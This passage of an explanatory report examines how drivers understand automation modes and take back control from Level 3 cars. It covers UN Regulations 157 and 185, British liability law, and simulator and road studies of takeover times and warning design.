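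### Beliefs that drivers bring with them

The same team reanalysed the sixteen drives to find out why the errors occurred. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, matched the videos with what drivers had said at the wheel and in interviews afterwards. Using different categories this time, they counted 64 errors, 31 with display A and 33 with display B. The redesign had changed the mix of errors without reducing their number.

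Many errors followed from expectations drivers already had. One driver had read about self-driving cars in the city and wanted to use Level 3 there, although the briefing had limited it to highways. Others treated the Level 2 system as the cruise control they knew from home. One driver said, "I consider myself responsible 100% of the time", and some thought the law required this. A driver who believes this may keep holding the wheel in Level 3 even if she understands the display perfectly.

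In two cases, drivers failed to take over because they were mistaken about the mode. When the car issued a takeover request, they adjusted their hands on the wheel instead of pressing the buttons that would give them control. They thought the request was a warning about how they were holding the wheel, as a Level 2 system might give. Their response might have worked in a car approved under Regulation 157, which may switch to manual control during a takeover request once the driver has taken hold of the wheel and is looking at the road.

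Novakazi and colleagues attributed 24 of the 25 cases of mode confusion to misunderstanding the system's purpose, meaning how much of the driving it is supposed to do. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person who is wrong about that will nearly always look confused about the mode. The researchers also assigned each error to a single main cause, using categories from Novakazi's earlier work. Their argument is better supported by the finding that similar errors persisted with a display designed specifically to prevent them.

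### Light at the edge of vision

Both Gothenburg displays sat in the instrument panel, where a driver has to look for them. Another group of researchers used a driving simulator to try coloured lights on the rim of the steering wheel, in a strip below the windscreen and in the footwell. As the simulated car switched modes, the lights turned white for manual driving, blue for Level 2 and cyan for Level 3. In Level 2, only two segments at the top of the wheel lit up, to suggest where the driver's hands belonged. The strip below the windscreen showed the current mode in the middle and an available or requested mode at its edges.

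Participants drove a route of about 15 minutes three times, once with icons and sounds alone, once with steady lights added, and once with lights that also blinked when the mode changed. During manual and Level 2 driving, they received riddles on a tablet and had to decide whether it was safe to answer yet. The lights in the steering wheel were useful for momentary information, and those below the windscreen were useful for showing the mode permanently. The footwell lights had little or no benefit.

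These results support the UN requirement for a signal near the driver's line of sight, and the use of the steering wheel for it. The choice of colours is more questionable, because blue and cyan are similar and in this car the difference between them showed whether the driver had to watch the road or could look away. The researchers chose the colours after asking 68 people online how much automation each of eight colours suggested. Cyan ranked first and blue second.

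Tinga and colleagues also settled on a design that gives the cabin a different ambience in each mode. They refined it in virtual reality with 18 people, revising the prototype between test sessions as problems appeared. Participants understood the result well and found it usable and not very demanding. This method removes faults quickly, but it doesn't show whether the final version works better than a simpler display. The team recommended further tests in simulators and on the road.

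### Measuring mode awareness

These studies measured different things, which explains much of the apparent disagreement among them. The survey measured knowledge by asking people who was steering and whether they had to hold the wheel. The Gothenburg study mainly measured behaviour. The 82.5 percent who knew the rule without a reminder are not directly comparable with the five in sixteen who broke it, because each person answered the survey question once, while each driver was filmed for 45 minutes and could let go at any time.

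A driver can know which mode the car is in and still act as if it were in another. Sarter and Woods found something similar in pilots who could describe the automatic throttle correctly after failing to disconnect it. In the Swedish car, a driver might have known she was back in Level 2 and let go of the wheel out of a habit she had picked up in Level 3 minutes earlier. She would still score as fully aware of the mode on a questionnaire.

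Behaviour can also be a misleading sign of which mode a driver thinks is on. In two of the eleven hands-off cases, the driver's hands hovered just beside the wheel, so the driver was probably testing the system and knew which mode was on. A driver who holds the wheel in Level 3 may be confused about the mode or may not trust the car. Comments and interviews help to separate these explanations, but drivers who have to talk about what they are doing, with researchers in the car, may pay more attention to the modes than they would in everyday driving.

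The number of modes also matters. The survey did not include Level 3, so nobody in it could mistake Level 2 for Level 3. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues (2018) in which drivers made more mode errors when they alternated between the two levels than when they had only Level 2. A display that works in a car with one automated mode may therefore not work in a car with several, and most of today's evidence about comprehension comes from cars with only one.

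In a stricter test, researchers would interrupt a drive at unannounced times and ask the driver which mode is active, what she has to do, and what would happen if she braked. Comparing her answers with what she was doing at the time would show whether she had misread the display, misunderstood the mode, or ignored a duty she knew about. Each fault needs a different remedy, and only misreading the display is mainly a matter of display design.

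### Which features have support

A permanent reminder of the driver's duty, in words as well as an icon, has the best support. It improved understanding in a large randomised comparison, and the road study points weakly in the same direction. None of these studies shows that it still keeps drivers' hands on the wheel after months of use, when they have become used to the words. The advice from Tinga and colleagues to hint at allowed activities does not really contradict this, because missing a hint that she may open her laptop only inconveniences a driver, whereas missing a hint to hold the wheel could cause a crash.

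Simulator evidence supports using light in the steering wheel or below the windscreen in addition to icons, but not in place of them. There is also some evidence for showing the time left in a mode, which earlier studies reviewed by Tinga and colleagues found helped drivers choose suitable activities. Regulation 157's display rules do not require this, but they do require a sound at deactivation. The case for the sound is mostly common sense, and some drivers missed one on the road, which is a reason not to rely on it.

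The letter "A", the word "AUTO" and the colours are conventions, and none of these experiments compared "AUTO" with another label. A convention can still help if every manufacturer follows it, because drivers then have to learn it only once. Manufacturers don't all use the same colours, however. The displays that the Delft survey drew on used green, blue, white, or green and white together for active assistance. The simulator used blue for assistance and cyan for Level 3. Regulation 157's status-display rules prescribe no colour. A driver who has learned in her own car that blue means "keep watching" could hire a car in which blue means she may stop watching.

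## The takeover request step by step

United Nations Regulation 157 lets carmakers choose their own colours, but it fixes the order of events, and some of the timing, when the driver of a Level 3 car has to take over again. It calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and a fallback manoeuvre a "minimum risk manoeuvre". After the request starts, the automated system must keep driving until the driver has taken over or the car has stopped. So when roadworks triggered a request on the commuter's trip, the car kept steering and braking while she put her phone away.

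### What triggers a request

| Trigger | Example | When the request must start |
|---|---|---|
| Planned event | The car is about to leave the motorway | Early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody responds |
| Unplanned event | Roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, a load fallen from a lorry | When the car detects it |
| Failure | A sensor stops working | Immediately on detection |
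| Driver absent | She unfastens her seat belt, or leaves her seat for more than a second | At once |
| Driver unavailable | She falls asleep | After a warning of at most 15 seconds |
| Driver's own input | She presses a pedal or switches on the indicator | At once, if the input is firm enough to look deliberate |

Engineers expect even "unplanned" events to happen sooner or later, and the manufacturer has to declare in advance which types of situation will make the car issue a takeover request. Every trigger in the table also depends on the car detecting something.

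### Checking that somebody can respond

A sleeping driver can't respond to a takeover request, so the car has to monitor her throughout the automated drive. It must treat her as unavailable unless at least two separate signs have shown within the last 30 seconds that she could take over. The regulation's examples are blinking, eye closure, a conscious movement of the head or body, and use of a control that only the driver can reach. The check tests whether she is awake and in position. She does not have to watch the road and can pass the check while reading an email.

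If the car doesn't detect the signs that the driver is available to take over, or can monitor fewer than two of them, it must immediately give a distinctive warning. The warning ends when the driver takes appropriate action. If it lasts 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request.

Together, these limits can allow a car to travel for more than a minute with nobody able to drive it. Suppose the driver faints at 130 km/h just after the car has registered two signs that she is available. Thirty seconds may pass before the warning, 15 more before the request and another ten before the fallback manoeuvre, which then takes about nine seconds to stop the car. In those 64 seconds, the car travels just over 2.1 km. It may react sooner, and probably would with a good monitoring system. The car also keeps driving itself during the delay, so the delay becomes dangerous mainly if something else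 goes wrong in that minute and a person has to take over at once.

### From the first signal to a standstill

Suppose a driver does not respond to a request at 130 km/h, the highest speed Regulation 157 allows, and the car holds that speed until the fallback manoeuvre begins.

| Time since the request started | What the car must do | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Show a visual signal and add a sound, a vibration or both; stop any entertainment on its built-in screens | 0 m |
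| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalate the warning, which must now include vibration | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Start the fallback manoeuvre and switch on the hazard lights | 361 m |
| About 19 seconds | Reach a standstill, if it brakes at 4 m/s² | 524 m |

At 130 km/h, the car travels 130 ÷ 3.6 = 36.1 metres per second, so it covers 361 m in ten seconds. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) = 163 m. Under Regulation 157, manufacturers are to aim for no more than 4 m/s² during the fallback manoeuvre, and gentler braking would lengthen this distance. The car may slow down during the request, which would shorten the braking distance, but it may stop at that stage only if the situation requires it, for example because something blocks the lane.

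For a planned event, engineers have to work backwards from these figures. A car travelling at a constant 130 km/h has to issue its request at least 524 m before the point where automated driving must end. At 60 km/h, the same calculation gives about 200 m.

The rule about entertainment applies only to the car's own screens. A film on the central display stops when the request starts, but one on the driver's phone keeps playing, so she has to notice the request from its sound or vibration. Whether four and ten seconds suit real drivers depends on how quickly people respond, which researchers have measured in many experiments.

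The car must also show a picture of hands and a steering wheel, and the manufacturer may add text to it. Level 2 cars use much the same picture to remind drivers to keep hold of the wheel. Two of the drivers in Gothenburg mistook a takeover request for such a reminder, and the required picture could make that mistake more likely.

### Ten seconds is not a warning distance

The ten-second rule sets the earliest moment for the fallback manoeuvre, but the hazard may be less than ten seconds away. To be approved for 130 km/h, a car needs sensors with a range of at least 150 m. At that speed, a car that first detects a stationary lorry 150 m ahead will reach it in just over four seconds.

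Regulation 157 therefore requires the car to deal with the lorry without the driver's help. The system must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any speed at which it operates. Braking at 5 m/s² from 130 km/h takes 130 m, which is just within the sensors' range. If a collision is so close that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent it, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre by braking, fully if necessary, or swerving. A takeover request is for situations that the car can manage for a while but not indefinitely.

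After a severe failure, the car may begin the fallback manoeuvre immediately. Severe failures include loss of the power supply, brake failure, a sudden loss of tyre pressure and a severe failure of the automated system itself, such as the loss of an essential electronic control unit. Regulation 157 accepts that the car may then no longer meet the other requirements, but it must still try to hand over safely. Manufacturers have to declare which failures they count as severe, and these should be very rare. A driver who has learned that she always gets ten seconds is therefore slightly wrong, and she would most need the time in these exceptional cases.

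### How the driver takes control

The driver can end a request by pressing the button that switches the system off. The button must be designed to prevent accidental use, for instance by requiring a double press, and the car must make sure that she is in control of the steering when she presses it. She can also end the request by steering firmly enough to override the system, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel.

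During a takeover request, the driver has an easier option, which is to take hold of the wheel and look up. The car has to confirm that she is attentive. It can check that she is looking at the mirrors or mainly at the road ahead, or that her head is turned towards the driving task. This test is stricter than the availability check, which she could pass while reading a book.

The easy option can mislead a driver who thinks the car is only reminding her to hold the wheel. When she grips it and glances at the road, the car switches to manual driving. The regulation doesn't require a separate sound for this switch if the takeover request already included one. She therefore has to notice that the warning has stopped and the symbol has gone out, and understand that this means she is driving. If she thinks she only needed to grip the wheel, she may go back to her email.

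If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car slows as she wishes and issues a takeover request, but the automated system stays on and keeps steering. This sensibly protects someone who stamps on the pedal in surprise, but it also gives drivers another rule about the brake to learn, since touching a pedal in the Gothenburg car could switch assistance off completely. If the car detects an imminent collision, it may also reduce or ignore her input to any control, and it may delay switching off until the danger has passed.

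Once the system is off, Regulation 157 bans starting another function that continuously steers or controls speed. It does allow a corrective steering function to support the driver at first and then fade, so that the driver gets used to steering again. Safety systems such as automatic emergency braking must stay on.

### When nobody takes over

In the fallback manoeuvre, the car looks for the stopping place that reduces the risk most under the circumstances, which might be the hard shoulder or its own lane. A car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there. It normally waits three seconds before starting the lane change and uses its indicator instead of the hazard lights while moving across. A car limited to 60 km/h may stop where it is. This is less dangerous in a traffic jam, where other cars are also slow, than on an open motorway.

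The warnings must become more urgent when the manoeuvre starts, for example by flashing red, and the car may brake sharply but briefly to rouse the driver. She can still take control at any point. If she doesn't, the system switches off once the car has stopped, leaving the hazard lights on, and the car will not move again without manual input. She cannot use the automated mode again until she has restarted the engine, which may prompt a driver who slept through a request to think about what happened.

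### Regulation 185 sets goals instead of seconds

Regulation 157 covers only one kind of driving on one kind of road, whereas UN Regulation 185, which the UN forum adopted in June 2026, covers automated driving in general, in cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles. It relies more on a manufacturer's safety management and on monitoring after sale than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Under the UN timetable, it should enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless too many countries object. Global Technical Regulation 26 sets the same technical requirements for countries that approve cars under a different treaty.

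Both texts separate features that need a "fallback user" from features that do not, as the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT explains in *The UN GTR for ADS*. This division roughly matches the border between Levels 3 and 4. For features that need one, the car must verify that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control, and must bring itself to a safe state if nobody responds. The fallback user has to be "suitably engaged", which includes touching the steering wheel and looking at the area that matters for driving, according to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes a rule from the draft of the twin text that requires the car to immediately indicate success or failure when someone tries to start an automated feature. Regulation 157 likewise requires a visual signal in either case.

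Sidley also found that the draft twin text sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. Manufacturers instead have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). One carmaker might then defend an eight-second request and another a thirty-second one. This approach can suit robotaxis, lorries and family cars, which a fixed number of seconds could not. But drivers can no longer assume that a request in a hired car will work like one in their own car.

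Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council evidently found the text on handovers too loose. In September and October 2026 they proposed amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Several would add to Regulation 185 provisions that Regulation 157 already contains.

| | Regulation 157 | Proposed for Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Visual, plus sound or vibration | Visual, plus sound or vibration, until the handover is complete or called off |
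| Escalation | Within 4 seconds, with vibration | If the person is not re-engaging within an expected time; vibration if she must respond immediately |
| Entertainment | Stops on built-in screens | Stops if the car provides or enables it |
| Confirming the driver | She holds the wheel and is attentive | She is in a position to operate the controls, is looking at relevant areas and has responded appropriately |
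| No response | Fallback no earlier than 10 seconds after the start | Fallback once the time available has run out |

The proposed test of the driver is probably better than checking for a touch on the wheel. A sensor can easily detect a touch, but a touch is little evidence that she could brake.

Another amendment would let the car announce a coming handover without formally starting it. A car could then tell the driver that she will have to drive in two minutes, and keep her film playing until it issues the request. The current text does not clearly define when a handover begins, so manufacturers may disagree about whether such a notice starts one.

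In the most novel proposal, the car would gradually reduce its own steering and braking as the driver took over, and increase them again if the vehicle began to respond unsafely. This would protect a driver who grabs the wheel too hard. However, the driver and the software would both be steering for a few seconds, and the driver would need to know how much control she had. The five sponsors also want the car to notify her promptly if it cancels the handover, and to give the reason.

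These rules could still change. A new UN working group on automated driving will first meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments. It will consider, among other things, how similar interfaces should be from one car to another. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain has pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them. Authorities may therefore check the same handover rule in different ways.

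The regulation also leaves open where the car should stop. It sets out when a car must reach a safe state but not how, according to a draft amendment to the official guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under the draft, the car should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on.

China's mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026, applies from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Chinese delegate told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national regulation was based on the draft global text, with additional and more detailed provisions. Carmakers may therefore have less freedom over handovers in China than under Regulation 185.

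### Should the car fall back to driver assistance?

The German and British proposal of December 2025 would allow a takeover request to end with a switch from automated driving to driver assistance instead of manual driving. The question was still open when the UN forum voted. A month earlier, the working group had listed such transitions among existing items that needed amendment or improvement, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

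The idea has merit because a driver who has just looked up from a book may steer badly at first, and a car that keeps her in her lane would give her time to settle. Some of the Gothenburg drivers expected to return to Level 2 anyway.

After a fallback to assistance, the driver would have to watch everything, even though the car still steered exactly as it had while she was reading. Under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, assistance never replaces the driver, and she remains responsible for control. Drivers often learn which mode they are in from how the car behaves, and a car that starts to drift is a stronger sign than any icon that she is driving. The ban in Regulation 157 preserves that cue.

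A limited version might keep most of the benefit. The car would switch to assistance, with a different sound and symbol, only after confirming that the driver was holding the wheel and watching the road. If it switched before checking, a driver who missed the request could be asleep while responsible for supervising the car. Regulation 157 already allows corrective steering, which achieves much the same thing more safely because it fades out by itself.

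### Who is responsible during the request

Regulation 157 governs the car and leaves the person's duties to national law. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car the "user-in-charge". While an authorised automated feature is driving, she does not commit an offence through the way the car drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. The company behind the feature answers to the regulator for the driving. She remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance and children's seat belts.

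This protection continues when a takeover request starts. The Act gives her a transition period, which must be long enough for her to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely and legally until the period ends. Her protection ends when she takes control or the period runs out, whichever comes first.

Suppose the period lasts ten seconds. If the car runs into the vehicle ahead at second six, while she is still putting down her book, she has committed no driving offence. If she has still not responded at second twelve, and the car is braking to a halt with its hazard lights on, the law treats her as the driver, although the software is still operating the controls. This rule gives people a strong reason to respond, and it spares courts from having to decide how much control she had at each moment. It is harsher on someone who missed the request because she was ill or the warning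 was poor, and it makes the quality of the warning a legal matter as well as a technical one. Courts cannot yet apply the Act to such cases, because Britain still has to write the secondary legislation that will bring it into operation, according to the law firm Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*.

Courts will also need to know exactly when each step took place. Regulation 157 requires a recorder that logs every takeover request with its cause, every deactivation and every fallback manoeuvre. Its timestamps need to be accurate only to within one second, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 36 m. The recorder must still preserve the order of events that fall within the same second. The four causes of deactivation it must log are the button, steering, braking and accelerating. It doesn't have to log a driver who only takes hold of the wheel and looks up, so an investigator might struggle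 to prove that the driver meant to take over.

### Where Level 3 stands

BMW and Mercedes-Benz, the two German carmakers that brought Level 3 to their customers, have paused it for commercial reasons. Padeanu reported that BMW cites weak demand. Mercedes-Benz left its system out of the revised S-Class because of modest demand and high production costs, according to the German newspaper Handelsblatt. Poor sales are not evidence of how well drivers responded to takeover requests.

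The takeover rules help to explain why the product was hard to sell. BMW's system works only up to 60 km/h, the range in which Regulation 157 sets its lightest requirements. Up to that speed, the sensors need a range of only 46 m, and the car doesn't have to be able to change lanes in a fallback manoeuvre. The required range rises to 90 m at 100 km/h and 150 m at 130 km/h. A system cheap enough to sell is therefore useful mainly in traffic jams, and one that lets the driver read on an open motorway needs far better hardware. Level 2 assistance avoids most of this cost because the driver still watches the road. It can offer hands-free driving at 130 km/h for less money, but the driver can't read.

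In China, by contrast, the state is leading the introduction of Level 3 cars. In December 2025 it approved two, the Arcfox saloon and a Changan model limited to 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing. The mandatory standard will give other manufacturers fixed requirements to build to. The Arcfox cars in Beijing had averaged only about 5,000 km each by mid-October 2026, too little to show how often a driver fails to respond to a takeover request.

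## How quickly and how well people take over

Regulation 157 normally gives a driver at least ten seconds between the start of a takeover request and the fallback manoeuvre. In most experiments, people make their first input in about three seconds, but they may need longer to work out where any roadworks are or whether the next lane is free.

### From the signal to steady driving

If the commuter is typing an email on her phone when the handover request sounds, she has to go through several stages before she is driving properly again. Researchers can observe some of these stages much better than others.

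| Stage | What researchers can record |
|---|---|
| Noticing the request | Little directly; later movements show that she noticed |
| Looking up | Her first glance at the road |
| Moving hands and feet to the controls | Contact with the wheel and pedals |
| Understanding the scene | Mirror checks, or answers to questions about the traffic |
| Acting | Steering angle and brake pressure |
| Regaining stable control | Position in the lane, harshness of braking, distance from the hazard |

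The stages of a takeover overlap, since a driver's hands may reach the wheel while she is still looking for the car behind her. Most studies report the takeover time, which runs from the request to the first deliberate control input. Researchers commonly count an input once the wheel has turned by two degrees or the brake pedal has moved a tenth of its travel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) defines takeover time by the driver's first conscious input, but a sensor cannot distinguish a conscious turn of the wheel from a reflex.

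Drivers can make a first input before they understand the situation because it requires so little knowledge. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time people took to get their hands and feet ready hardly changed across situations, perhaps because this movement is close to a reflex. A driver can brake knowing only that something is wrong, but to steer around an obstacle she needs to know which side is free. In *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (Chu, Lo and Huang, 2026), people given the most effective signal made their first input after 1.38 seconds on average but only began to steer around the roadworks after 2.13 seconds. Part of this gap comes from the instructions, which told them to brake first.

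A fast takeover can be a bad one. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) report in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* that, in several studies, people under time pressure or heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. To judge the quality of a takeover, researchers also look at how far the car strayed from its lane, how abruptly it moved and how close it came to a collision. Liang and colleagues found 38 such indicators in use and no agreed standard. The indicators can also conflict, because braking hard keeps the car further from the obstacle but frightens the people inside.

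### What 129 studies found

The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues remains the broadest collection of takeover times. It covers 520 average times from 129 studies of 4,556 people, published from 2000 to 2018, with a few of the averages estimated from medians. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. A car at 130 km/h travels 98 m in that time.

Takeover times vary widely, mostly because the experiments asked people to do different things. In one study near the fast end, people had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds. At the slow end, people saw a 60-second countdown and took almost 20 seconds to take over because they had no reason to hurry.

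Comparisons within the same study are more informative, because they hold most other conditions constant.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower |
| Visual task with hands free, instead of no task | 0.29 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no task* | 1.19 s slower |
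| Surrounding traffic, instead of an empty road* | 0.49 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Takeover request, instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| Sound or vibration, instead of a visual signal alone* | 1.41 s faster |

\* Five or fewer studies.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how fast people can take over and how fast they are motivated to. Drivers with more time sensibly check the mirrors or adjust their seating position before they take control, so the first row does not mean that extra time does harm. This distinction may also explain why the meta-analysis found no clear effect of age. Reactions slow as people get older, but older drivers may also be more cautious and less absorbed in a film.

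Drivers holding a device can take longer to move their arms to the wheel than to perceive and process a takeover request. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices when a takeover might be urgent, and suggest a mounted display instead.

Tasks that mainly occupied the mind or the ears made no significant difference to average takeover time. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer simulator experiment with a similar result. People took over for either a pedestrian or a crash scene while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or doing a memory task. The type of hazard affected their driving more than the task did, and the pedestrian led to longer and more variable manoeuvres. A car that monitors only how distracted the driver is would therefore miss much of what makes a takeover difficult.

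### How much time to give

A *time budget* is the time between the takeover request and the moment the machine can no longer cope or reaches the hazard. Liang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 articles, divide it into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left after the driver's first input, when she finishes understanding the scene and carries out her manoeuvre. The tabulated studies recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. People in these studies took an average of 2.65 seconds to make their first input, which left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. Most of a good time budget therefore comes after the first input, the moment that most experiments measure. One cited experiment compared buffers of three, four, five and six seconds, and found that four seconds was the shortest that met the researchers' target for collisions.

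Liang and colleagues propose that the relation between time budget and outcome follows an upside-down U. If the budget is much too short, the driver overreacts or crashes. As it grows, she has time to understand the situation, and the takeover becomes safer and more comfortable. Beyond a certain point, more time no longer improves her driving, and the overall outcome slowly gets worse.

If the time budget is too long, the request may come before the driver can see a reason for it. She looks up, sees an ordinary stretch of motorway and may take the request for a false alarm. If this happens often, she may learn to finish her email before responding. An early request also cuts into the time she has for other activities, which was her reason for using the automated mode.

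The curve is still a proposal, and Liang and colleagues describe the experiments needed to measure it. The rising side has good support, but the evidence for the falling side concerns convenience and trust more than crashes. Wan and Wu (2018) tested time budgets from 3 to 60 seconds. According to Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, the probability of a crash stayed near zero above ten seconds. In another study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. But short experiments would probably miss any habit of ignoring requests, because that could take weeks of false alarms to develop.

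The best time budget for a takeover also depends on speed, so a carmaker can't pick one that suits every situation. Liang and colleagues cite a study that found seven seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

### Why the average misleads

The time allowed for a takeover has to be long enough for slow drivers too. Takeover times are skewed because they can't be less than zero, but a few people take very long. Published averages give little information about how many drivers are this slow.

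A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Assume that takeover times follow a *lognormal* distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. If the mean is *m* and the standard deviation is *s*, then

σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²) and μ = ln *m* − σ²/2

share of people slower than *t* = 1 − Φ((ln *t* − μ)/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5, σ is 0.472 and μ is 0.987. Ten seconds then lies 2.79 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve, and about 0.3 percent of people are slower than that.

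| Assumed takeover times | Over 6 s | Over 7 s | Over 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 3 s, standard deviation 1.5 s | 4% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Mean 5 s, standard deviation 3 s | 27% | 19% | 6% |

The means, standard deviations and shape of the curve are assumed, not measured. The second row might describe drivers who are holding phones and see no urgency. Its standard deviation is larger as well as its mean because Zhang and colleagues found that the two rise together, with a correlation of 0.82.

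The mean is two thirds higher in the second row than in the first, but the share of people who need more than ten seconds is more than twenty times as high. The six-second column matters because a driver who needs four seconds after her first input has to make that input by the sixth second of a ten-second budget. In the second row, more than a quarter of drivers would be too late.

A car approved under Regulation 157 carries out its fallback manoeuvre if the driver is late to take over, so lateness does not automatically lead to a crash. But in the first row, drivers would still leave about one request in 370 unanswered for ten seconds, and some of those could end with a car stationary on a motorway.

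The shape of the distribution matters as much as the average. A normal distribution with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds would put about two people in a million above ten seconds, compared with 0.3 percent for the lognormal. Researchers cannot distinguish the two curves with a typical experiment, because even if the lognormal is right, an experiment in which 40 people each take over once has a 90 percent chance of including nobody slower than ten seconds.

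Combining many experiments does not solve this, because some of them excluded people who never responded from their averages. Zhang and colleagues say that their data cannot show which time budget is safe, and they ask researchers to publish the time of each takeover. A smooth curve cannot represent a driver who has fallen asleep, and the car has to use driver monitoring to detect that she is asleep.

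### Signals for drivers who cannot hear

Most research on takeover requests relies on sound, which some drivers cannot hear. Chu and colleagues tested alternatives with 40 people in a simulator. Half wore earplugs under headphones playing white noise to simulate hearing loss. The request was a picture on the display, a vibration in the seat, or both. It conveyed a simple alert, an instruction to steer left or right, or information about where another car was approaching.

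People responded fastest to the combination, starting to steer after 2.13 seconds on average, compared with 2.50 for the picture and 2.55 for the vibration. They were slowest, at 2.94 seconds, when a vibration signalled which way to steer and there was no picture, probably because the pattern was new to them and they had to work out what it meant.

The simple alert with both signals produced the quickest first reactions but also the most abrupt driving. Peak acceleration averaged 9.1 m/s², close to the limit of ordinary tyres' grip on a dry road. When the combined signal also showed where the other car was, the average peak fell to 7.6 m/s². Chu and colleagues suggest using a simple alert when time is short and giving more information when the driver has time to use it.

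People with blocked hearing performed about as well as the others, but groups of 20 are too small to show that hearing makes no difference. Nobody in the experiment had hearing loss, and deaf drivers may have learned to scan the road differently.

Even so, the results show a weakness in Regulation 157, which requires vibration only once the warning escalates. A deaf driver who is looking at her phone could miss the warning for the first four of the ten seconds she has to take over. Requiring vibration from the start should cost little, because the car needs the hardware anyway.

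### Preparing the driver before the request

A *two-stage* warning first alerts the driver that a takeover is coming and later signals her to act. This could avoid the main drawback of a long time budget, because the first signal gives her time to prepare and the second remains urgent. The proposed amendment to Regulation 185 would similarly let a car announce a coming handover.

Wang, Luo and colleagues used peppermint scent as the early signal in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026). Eighteen people, 23 years old on average, supervised a simulated car for 20 monotonous minutes before each takeover request. They then heard a beep and had to respond to a stationary vehicle ahead. An experimenter released the scent three seconds before the beep, at the same time as it, or not at all.

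| Arrangement | Average takeover time | Collisions | People who reported smelling the scent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 3.78 s | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Scent and sound together | 3.18 s | 7 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| Scent three seconds earlier | 2.12 s | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The early scent looks best, but only two of eight people noticed it. The researchers also lost 21 of their 54 planned trials to equipment problems, and each arrangement used a different version of the driving scenario. Wang and colleagues therefore do not claim that the scent helped. They argue that experimenters can know when they release a scent but not when the driver smells it. A sound or light seems much more practical for an early warning.

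The collisions are more informative than the takeover times. Sixteen of the 33 trials ended in a crash, although drivers took over in two to four seconds on average and only had to monitor the road. The scenario was deliberately demanding, but the crashes support Regulation 157's requirement that a car be able to stop for a stationary vehicle without the driver's help.

Drivers can also be prepared to take over long before any request. In *Buzz Buzz*, Pandey (2021) had people play the game Fruit Ninja in a simulated Level 4 car while vibration patterns told some of them about road and traffic conditions. Those who felt the vibrations answered more questions about the situation correctly and looked up less often, and they seemed to play equally well. Such cues could give drivers some of the understanding they would otherwise have to build up after the request. But Pandey measured awareness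 and nobody had to take over, so the study did not test this. Looking up less often also carries a risk, because a driver who relies on the vibrations will miss whatever the car fails to detect.

### Requests that adapt to the driver

A car could also give more time to a driver who needs it. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) ran two simulator studies of how requests might adapt. One, with 37 people, compared time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds. The other, with 29 people, compared a warning in the driver's line of sight with one on a tablet beside the steering wheel. Participants typed text or searched for items on a screen until the request came, and the researchers measured how long they took to press a button on the wheel.

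Gomaa and colleagues recommend longer time budgets and a display in the line of sight for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings. For hazards in simple surroundings, they recommend shorter time budgets and a lower display. The first recommendation fits the other evidence that traffic slows people down. The second is harder to accept as a general rule, because if a car detects a hazard twelve seconds ahead, its designers would need very strong evidence to delay the warning. A button press also shows only that the driver has accepted control, and she may not yet be ready to steer.

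A more basic difficulty with adaptive timing is that the car must predict the driver's takeover time before it issues the request. Liang and colleagues consider traffic data and sensors on the steering wheel and pedals well tested for this purpose, but measures of mental state, such as heart rate, less reliable. If the car predicts three seconds for a driver who needs eight, it may give her less time than a fixed budget would.

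A cautious design would use the prediction only to give drivers more time, never less. For example, a car that detects a phone in the driver's hand could ask her earlier than usual to take over at the end of the motorway. This only works for events that can be detected in advance, and not for sudden ones such as a load falling off a lorry.

### What simulators leave out

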